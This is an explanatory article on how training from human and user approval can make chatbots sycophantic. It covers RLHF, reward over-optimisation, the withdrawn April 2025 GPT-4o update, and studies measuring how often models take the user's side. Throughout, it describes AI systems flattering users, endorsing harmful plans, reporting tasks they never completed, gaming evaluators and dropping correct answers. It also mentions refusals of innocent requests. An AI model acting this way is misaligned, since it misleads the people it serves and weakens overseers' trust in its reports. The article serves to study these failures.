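# Why AI systems trained to satisfy people may tell them what they want to hear

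## What the argument says and what it assumes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from approval. During training, people or computer programs judge a chatbot's responses, and the chatbot is adjusted to give more responses like the ones they favoured. This method has made chatbots far more useful. But people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, brings good news or sounds confident, and a system that learns from their approval may come to give such answers even when they are false. The best-known form of this problem is sycophancy, which researchers use to mean endorsing what a user believes, wants or has done when accuracy or sound judgement counts against it. Sycophancy drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

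### How developers train a chatbot

In the first stage of training, a language model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with governors, senators and fragments of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has the same kind of base but went through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

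That further training begins with imitation. Developers show the model many questions with good answers, and it picks up the format. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more frequent. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges a response, and may be a user, a paid rater, a program or another model.

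In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgements, though only indirectly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that became standard, for an OpenAI model with the name InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. For some 13,000 prompts they trained the company's GPT-3 model on example answers. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked the model's own responses, between four and nine at a time. The researchers then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training sets these numbers so that the gap between two responses, A and B, matches how often raters choose one over the other:

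$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

In the last stage the policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the policy towards the high scorers. No person judged anything at this point. The quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is, in simplified form,

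$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where the distance is a statistical measure, the KL divergence, of how much the policy's probabilities have moved. The penalty is there because a policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint can drift into nonsense. A small β lets training push the policy further towards high-reward responses, and so allows more of what researchers call optimisation pressure.

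Since late 2024 developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Lambert gives the example of adding all primes below 20. The program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, it runs the model's solution against a set of tests. This reward can differ from the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome, established independently of the evaluator's impression. Lambert recounts that his group first meant to put "ground truth" in the method's name but settled on "verifiable rewards" because in coding a check can accept many different solutions without a single correct answer to compare them with. A faulty program can also pass if the tests aren't thorough. Current systems go through many rounds of training and often mix verifiable rewards with rewards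 based on preferences. The last stage for DeepSeek's R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

### The premises

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Training makes behaviour more frequent when that behaviour has earned more reward.
2. The reward reflects what an evaluator believes about a response, and that belief can differ from the ground truth.
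3. On some prompts, a false but pleasing response earns more than a true one.
4. Training finds such responses.

It follows that a system trained this way may learn to give false, pleasing responses on those prompts.

Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behaviour almost by definition. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the objective as reinforcing behaviours with higher rewards and suppressing those with lower ones, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RLHF as making preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. The update does not depend on why a response scored well, so an answer that won because it flattered the rater is reinforced in the same way as one that won because it was right.

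It is also hard to dispute that, when people supply the judgements, the reward depends on what they believe. InstructGPT's contractors had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater might misread what the user had wanted. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicted their preferences with 72.4 per cent accuracy. The reward was therefore an imperfect estimate of judgements that could themselves be wrong. The researchers also chose to prioritise helpfulness in training, but in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers "really care about". A program that checks answers has no beliefs in the literal sense, but if its test is weak, its verdict can also be wrong.

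Most of the dispute is about whether false responses really do earn higher ratings, which is an empirical question about particular evaluators and prompts. If raters caught every falsehood and marked it down, training on their approval would make a model more truthful, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, GPT-3 made up information in 41 per cent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 per cent. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Because the comparison is with raw GPT-3, part of the improvement may come from the example answers used to train InstructGPT. Summaries are also easy to check, since the rater has the source text. Even so, these figures are evidence against the view that training on approval always makes a model less truthful. The argument requires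 only that a model can become more truthful on average and still learn to please on the prompts where its evaluators reward that.

Reinforcement learning works only on differences among the responses a model actually produces. Lambert notes that a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves at the start, because every attempt gets the same score; many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Similarly, reward can strengthen pleasing falsehoods only if they appear in some of the samples. A model trained on web text, which contains plenty of flattery and bluff, should easily produce some. How much reward then strengthens them depends largely on the optimisation pressure. With a strong KL penalty or a short training run, a small advantage in reward may have little effect. How much training amplifies a slight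 lean in the ratings is a mathematical question.

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert applies it to reward models under the heading of over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising through training while the quality that people wanted rises, peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, and the fault lies in what the reward measures.

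The argument does not assume that the system intends to deceive. Deception ordinarily means saying something that contradicts what one believes. Ouyang and colleagues had no way to infer what their model believed the correct answer to be, so they measured truthfulness (whether its statements were true) instead of honesty. The argument would also hold for a system with no beliefs, because it concerns only which responses become frequent.

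### Three behaviours, and plain error

Researchers use the argument to explain three behaviours that people often lump together, though the evaluator's position is different in each.

In sycophancy, the response matches an opinion or wish the evaluator already holds. For example, someone asks whether a business plan is sound, hoping to hear that it is, and the chatbot praises the plan. The evaluator may have all the relevant facts on the screen and still prefer the agreeable answer.

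A false success report is a statement that the system completed a task or took an action when it did not. It matters most with agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A person who asks an agent to fix a program may read the closing message and skip the long record of what the agent did. This is an example of partial observability, in which the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or of what resulted. The problem can arise even if the evaluator has no prior opinion, and the evaluator would mark the failure down if it were visible.

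Confident guessing occurs when a model lacks the answer and supplies one anyway, without a warning. Reward can favour this even when the grading is accurate. If a program gives 1 for the right number and 0 for everything else, abstention, an answer that says the system does not know or could not do the task, scores 0. A guess with one chance in ten of being right scores 0.1 on average. Human raters can also encourage confident guessing. Lambert's list of typical products of over-optimisation includes long, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful.

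Sycophancy is different from plain error. GPT-3 made things up before any rater had scored it, because predicting text does not guarantee true text. A chatbot that tells everybody that Sydney is the capital of Australia has learned a wrong fact, but one that answers "Canberra" to a neutral question and "Sydney" to a user who has just said they think it is Sydney is being sycophantic. Researchers can detect this by asking the same question while varying the user's stated opinion. They can check success reports by comparing the closing message with the record of actions, and check for guessing by comparing how sure the answers sound with how often they are right.

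### Earlier versions of the argument

Economists described this pattern long before chatbots existed. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analysed firms that reward workers on a supervisor's subjective assessment, and showed that these workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion in what they report. The incentive arises from the firm's need to motivate effort, not from a mistake in the pay scheme, and Prendergast found that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The nearest counterpart in RLHF is a stronger KL penalty, which also protects against the problem by weakening the influence of the reward. Monitoring the evaluators more closely is not an obvious fix either, because *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) lists the creation of yes men among the problems that arise when firms monitor supervisors' decisions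 directly. The parallel is limited because a worker can recognise the manager's opinion and choose to echo it, whereas reward alone can lead a policy to agree.

The best-known demonstration in machine learning involved a simulated robot and comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari games on human comparisons of video clips lasting one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and their instructions told them to judge only what they saw in the clip. The researchers knew that this left things out, so they removed the robot tasks' standard penalty for large forces at the joints, which a person watching a video cannot see.

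The robot appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work. It was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. The team dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth.

The 2017 paper also reports a different failure, in the tennis-like game Pong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endlessly repeating rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what counted as good play, and the remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changed. With the grasping robot, by contrast, more comparisons from the same camera angle would have strengthened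 the trick, because the evaluators were wrong about what they saw.

Two years later Paul Christiano, the first author of that paper, extended the point to society in an essay, *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error is powerful for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. It can be used to find what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't in the same way help Bob work out whether he should. Christiano likewise distinguished reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty from increasing their knowledge, and he imagined investors surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact on the world. He expected people to keep up for a while by noticing such failures and improving their measures, until the systems grew too complex for that. The essay is a forecast and reports no experiment. It adds the claim that the gap between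 pleasing people and helping them widens as the search for high-scoring behaviour becomes more powerful.

### What a case has to establish

Before treating a chatbot's flattery or an agent's report of work it never did as evidence for the argument, we need to know what was rewarded, who judged the behaviour, and what the judge could see. A rating for helpfulness and a rating for accuracy can favour different answers to the same prompt. A user with a stake in the answer, a contractor working through a queue, a program and another model will make different mistakes. What the judge could see fully explains the grasping robot's failure and also suggests how to fix it.

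The remaining question is how to show that the reward was the cause, and it is usually the hardest. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing one model before and after training, or two training runs that differ only in what they reward. Without such a comparison, it is easy to blame the wrong thing. In 2023, users complained of "too much RLHF" when chatbots refused innocent requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. Lambert thinks this charge was inaccurate and attributes the refusals to a combination of the training methods, the developers' guidelines for their data, and deployment settings such as the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything.

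## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

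Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from two OpenAI publications. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement that appeared within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a longer account dated 2 May. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem after a service outage.

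### How the new version behaved

Willison's favorite example came from Reddit. A user had asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's instinct for balancing absurdity. According to the post's title, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the business.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that Bloomberg had reported. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they embraced their hunger pangs and dizziness. They asked for affirmations celebrating that state, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

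These are anecdotes, and people share the most striking ones. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much more often the new version flattered or agreed. The older version had the problem too. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written soon after the second post, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before April. The update therefore made an existing tendency worse, and an explanation needs to account for that increase.

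### The reward from users' thumbs

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, it tests many small adjustments to the training separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. OpenAI says the reward in training is based on correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the response, and agreement with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It weights each of these, and the weights together determine what training favours.

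The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

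An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately could do this together. Suppose that the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while two new signals each give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Each new signal gets a weight of 20 per cent, taken from the main reward.

| Reward used in training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
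| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main reward and one new signal | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Main reward and both new signals | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If a developer tested either signal alone, training would still favour the frank answer. With both in place, the flattering answer scores slightly higher and training begins to favour it. OpenAI has not published the weights or scores it used, so nobody outside the company can say whether the real numbers were like this.

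The evaluators in this case were users, who rated answers to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone asking about a business plan rates the answer long before the business succeeds or fails. OpenAI made a related point in its first statement, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as when a user runs code that fails, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence of a good answer when the user has no way of noticing a fault.

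It isn't clear how new this reward was. The second post presents it as something the update introduced, and Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for a couple of years, had apparently not used it this way before. But the first post describes such feedback as one of the ordinary ways the company shapes its models' behaviour.

### Why the checks did not stop it

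Before release, OpenAI tested the model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related behaviours, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so they would not catch a model that praised a bad business plan.

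OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model at length, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to these vague concerns and released the update. In its second post, it called this decision "the wrong call".

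The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI says that these tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If training had taught the model to earn approval by agreeing with people, a test that counted approval would record that fault as an improvement, and so could not correct it before OpenAI decided whether to release the model. The expert testers were better placed to notice the fault because they were not asking for advice about their own lives and were comparing the model with a written standard.

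It is less clear how much engagement influenced the decision to launch the update. OpenAI included usage patterns among its measures but did not report the usage results. It attributed the launch to "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which could mean ratings, usage or both.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B results are good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it also said it was revising how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

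The first of these promises, to test for sycophancy, addresses the failure most directly because the test's result does not depend on whether the user was pleased. Rewarding long-term satisfaction is a partial remedy because it gives bad advice time to show its effects, but a user who never finds out that the advice was bad will stay satisfied.

### How far the diagnosis can be trusted

There is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Users noticed a difference within days, and OpenAI, which could compare the two versions directly, found the older one more balanced. The evidence that the thumbs reward in particular caused the change is weaker, although the case is often cited as proof that training on user ratings makes a chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI changed several things at once and described their effects cautiously, saying that the changes "may have played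 a part" and that feedback was "likely" an amplifier. It has not published a comparison between the April model and one trained identically but without the thumbs reward. OpenAI did test each change separately, but those tests cannot show whether the thumbs reward was responsible if, like the tests before release, they did not measure sycophancy.

People had earlier attributed the model's flattery to a phrase in its system prompt, but that explanation failed. When the first fix went out, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison obtained and compared the old and new system prompts. The old one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first believed the old phrase was the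 cause, but OpenAI later told him it was not. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer, which would make it a poor explanation for a sudden change. The new prompt was a stopgap, although OpenAI credited it with reducing much of the harm before the company restored the old model.

Memory may also have contributed, since a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more material to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a later study, described in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, earlier conversation made models more likely to mirror a user's political outlook only if it revealed something about that outlook. Memory could therefore have made the April model more agreeable to some users and hardly affected others. OpenAI did not explain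 how more recent data might have contributed.

The diagnosis is OpenAI's own. Only OpenAI had access to the training runs, and its account is unflattering about its decisions. But it also had reason to present the problem as a mistake in balancing rewards, which better tests would catch, rather than as a persistent risk of learning from approval, though it could be both. Researchers have trained smaller models on simulated user ratings under controlled conditions, and those experiments are better evidence that training on approval can make a model tell people what they want to hear. The April case shows that a leading developer, with far more data and several layers of checks, believes this also happened in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

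### The commercial incentive

Critics of the industry expect such episodes to recur because flattery is profitable. In *Science*, Myra Cheng and her colleagues (2026) report experiments in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that took their side. They argue that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish", since users like it and it drives engagement. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who did not work on that study, compared chatbots with social media in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). He thinks both keep people coming back through personalised feedback loops that learn "exactly what makes you tick".

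OpenAI's Nick Turley has argued the opposite, that a subscription business gains nothing from flattery, and there is a reasonable case for this. A social network that sells advertising earns more the longer people scroll, but a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many messages they send, and each extra message adds to the company's computing costs. The company needs subscribers to renew, and people should be more willing to renew a service that gives them sound advice than one that praises everything. On this view, OpenAI withdrew the April update because it was bad for both users and the business.

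The speed of the withdrawal supports Turley's view. OpenAI acted within three days of completing the release, even though the version had done well in its tests. Open flattery evidently has a commercial cost once people notice it and start posting it as a joke. But people do not always notice. The users in the A/B test liked the new version, and milder flattery might never have led to jokes or complaints. Customers who take agreement for good advice will also renew their subscriptions for that reason, and paying a fee does not correct their mistake.

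The two sides are partly answering different questions. Turley's argument is about whether a company would want its chatbot to flatter. But a company that gains nothing from flattery can still produce it by training on ratings and using the same ratings to choose between versions. By OpenAI's own account, this is roughly what happened in April 2025. The business model matters more for what the company does afterwards. A company paid by subscription can afford to give up some approval in exchange for accuracy, if it measures accuracy separately and is willing to release a version that users like slightly less. The same choice would be expensive for a company that earns money from the time users spend.

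### Sycophancy in later models

The models that followed GPT-4o appear to be less sycophantic, though still far from free of the problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, compared versions of ChatGPT through the public chat interface. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and less prone to escalate a conversation or reinforce a delusion. The auditors took this as a sign that companies' policy choices affect these behaviours, but they also found substantial levels of bad behaviour in the updated models. When they tested the same API endpoint (the address other software uses to reach a model) twice, two months apart, the results reversed completely. A model may therefore have changed since its score was published, even if its name is the same.

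Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automatic classifier over real conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude would push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, it found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and another classifier might use a different threshold. The differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. Relationships and spirituality, the two subjects with the highest rates, seldom have an agreed answer to check against.

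In November 2026 several news outlets reported that sycophancy was growing. UA.News relayed a report in *Nature* in an article titled *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The article listed approval of users' preferences among three tendencies that had become stronger. The headline of Vladimir Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine TechInsider said that models flatter more and more.

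The study behind these reports found more mixed results. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, the study fitted a trend line and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with the size first published. It defined a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. By that standard, 44 per cent of the findings had expired and another 34 per cent had weakened.

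Of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception, six had expired. One was the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, among the best-known signs of sycophancy in older models. One finding had strengthened, though it was narrower than the headlines suggested. Models' praise follows a user's stated preference more than it did when researchers first described the effect. The study was published on the web without peer review, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

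The way models are rewarded may help explain why the two tendencies moved in opposite directions. Programs now supply much of the reward, and they can penalize a model for dropping a correct answer to a mathematics problem. No program can check whether a poem deserved the praise it got, so the reward for praise still depends largely on someone's opinion. Queen and Zou did not test this explanation, and developers have changed many other things over the same period.

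Another study from the same month casts doubt on the good news. Researchers at University College London, working for UNESCO, asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed their correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, every model eventually endorsed false claims. The models had answered straightforward questions correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when they were repeatedly challenged.

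This is hard to reconcile with Queen and Zou's result. The London researchers used a more severe test, challenging the models repeatedly, but that does not explain the whole difference, because in eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection. The choice of models, the subject and the wording of the challenges may all matter. A model that no longer gives way on questions from earlier studies may still give way on questions about the climate.

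## Whether people prefer advice that takes their side

The argument depends on people rating pleasing answers above franker, better ones often enough to affect training, which is a more specific claim than that people like flattery. The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done, then tested how people respond to that approval. They studied advice about personal life, where no program can check the answer.

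### How often chatbots took the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. They used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human answer, usually a highly rated Reddit reply and occasionally a professional columnist's response. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post blamed the poster. The third contained 6,560 statements in which someone mentioned a potentially harmful action, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

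The models could give only a verdict on the Reddit disputes. They wrote freely for the other two sets, and GPT-4o sorted those replies into explicit approval, explicit refusal to approve, implicit approval and neutral. Human annotators who sorted a sample into the same four categories agreed with one another only 49 per cent of the time, but this rose to 84 per cent when the researchers counted only replies labelled as explicit approval or explicit refusal. The researchers therefore calculated the share of approvals among the explicit replies alone.

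Press accounts, including Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, reported that chatbots were 49 per cent more likely than people to affirm the user's point of view. The paper itself uses similar wording, but its figures are differences in percentage points. On the requests for advice, human answers approved 39 per cent of the time, and the results for each model in the October 2025 preprint average about 87 per cent. That is a gap of 48 points, so the models approved more than twice as often. The paper doesn't explain the figure of 49, but the differences for the three prompt sets (48, 51 and 47 points) average just under that.

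The figures of 51 and 47 are weaker evidence than the figure of 48. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes, while the human rate was zero because the researchers had selected only posts in which readers blamed the poster. A model that answered at random would have sided with the poster half the time. To tell a bias towards the user from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models blamed posters whom readers had cleared. Some individual answers do look like flattery. When someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park without bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

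The 47 per cent approval rate for the harmful actions covers only the replies that took a clear side, and there were no human answers to compare it with. About 77 per cent of the models' replies to these statements took no clear side, so only about 10 per cent of all replies explicitly approved. GPT-5's rate of 57 per cent comes from the 8 per cent of its replies that took a side.

Across all replies to the requests for advice, the models explicitly approved in 25 per cent of cases and people in 12 per cent. The bigger difference was in how rarely the models told anyone they were wrong. They explicitly withheld approval in only 3 per cent of their replies, compared with 19 per cent for people.

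### What agreement did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster. In one of these, the poster had told relatives about a pregnancy at a Christmas gathering three weeks after their sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that said either that they were in the wrong or that they were not.

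In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. They instructed both versions to be polite and empathic.

Participants then answered questions on scales that ran up to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was among those who received agreement.

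| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use the model again | +0.54 | +0.61 |

Agreement had large effects on people's judgement, particularly in the imagined disputes. People who received agreement there rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right than those who received criticism, and were 28 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read criticism. With real conflicts the effects were smaller, at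 25 and 10 per cent, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about what had happened.

### How strongly people preferred it

People's ratings of the model matter most for training, and these differed less between the groups. In the live chats, participants rated the agreeable model's replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The difference in quality ratings was a modest 0.46 points on a 7-point scale, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had received agreement would give the higher quality rating about 59 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Many people also rated criticism highly, and those who were told over eight turns that they had behaved badly gave the replies an average of a little above 5 out of 7.

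In the experiment with 804 people, some participants read replies in a neutral, machine-like style, and others read the same content rewritten as if by a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or whether they would make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to work as a remedy.

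Tone may have mattered more for the ratings. When the replies were neutral in style, agreement raised perceived quality by 0.64 points, intended reuse by 0.83 and moral trust by 0.61. The regression results in the preprint imply that in the friendly style the first two advantages fell to about 0.22 and 0.26, and the third disappeared. Only the drop in moral trust remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so the other two drops could be chance. But if the pattern holds, some of the apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of cold criticism, and developers could reduce the reward for flattery by making frank answers kinder.

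Another 801 people read the neutral replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person trusted the writer more and rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher. But the label made no significant difference to how far agreement changed people's view of the dispute, so knowing that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

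Participants also seemed not to notice that the agreeable model was taking their side by default, and some described it as fair or objective. In the live experiment, 7 per cent of those who talked to it mentioned objectivity in their written comments, compared with 8 per cent of those who talked to the critical model. A user who sees only one conversation cannot tell that the model would have approved of almost anything they described.

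The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Participants received either approval or disapproval, so the results can't show whether people liked being praised or disliked being condemned. The paper acknowledges this and explains that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A model could learn to avoid disapproval for either reason, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If people mostly dislike condemnation, a model that asks questions and describes the other person's view might be rated as highly as one that flatters.

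### When taking someone's side is good advice

Reddit verdicts are easy to criticize. The top comment is one anonymous stranger's opinion that other strangers voted for, and a sharp rebuke may win votes partly because it's entertaining. These voters are also bystanders, whereas the person who rates a chatbot's advice is usually the one who asked for it. We would therefore expect a gap between Reddit and chatbots if people prefer harsh advice for others and gentle advice for themselves. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead of Reddit's, so the choice of forum is less of a concern. But crowdworkers are bystanders too, and neither group's judgements establish who was actually at fault.

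A related objection is that the chatbot has heard only one side and can't question the sister-in-law, so it might reasonably give the user the benefit of the doubt. But Reddit readers saw the same one-sided account and still blamed the poster. The objection is stronger against the live experiment, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either person could have a reasonable case. Neither version of the model had a basis for its fixed verdict, and some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

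The person may also need support. Someone who has left a controlling partner and wonders whether they were selfish may benefit from hearing that they were not. This answer would please them and could well be right, and a model that gave it would not be sycophantic in the sense used here. Cheng and colleagues accept that endorsing people's actions in everyday advice is not always harmful. The 48-point gap therefore includes an unknown amount of good advice.

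*Science* later published Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), which accepted the experimental findings but raised questions about the method and its interpretation. In their reply, also in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is adequate. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement.

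These objections make it harder to say exactly how excessive chatbots' approval is, but they do less to weaken the claim that people reward approval regardless of merit. In the imagined disputes, participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the readers' verdict, and in the live chats they preferred a model whose verdict did not depend on the facts. A chatbot can also support a user while taking the other person into account. However, the agreeable model in the live experiment prompted users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, while the critical model did so far more often.

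### Sycophancy in Claude's conversations

A better measure would count only approval that the situation did not justify. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) attempts this with real conversations. From a sample of one million conversations in March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, and more often when the subject was relationships or spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude said the partner was in the wrong based only on the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

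The 9 per cent is much lower than Cheng and colleagues' figures, but the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted any explicit approval and left out replies that took no clear side. Anthropic counted replies that its classifier labelled excessive, as a share of all guidance conversations. The classifier was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, so it may share some of the blind spots of the models it assessed. Staff checked only a small subset of its results by hand.

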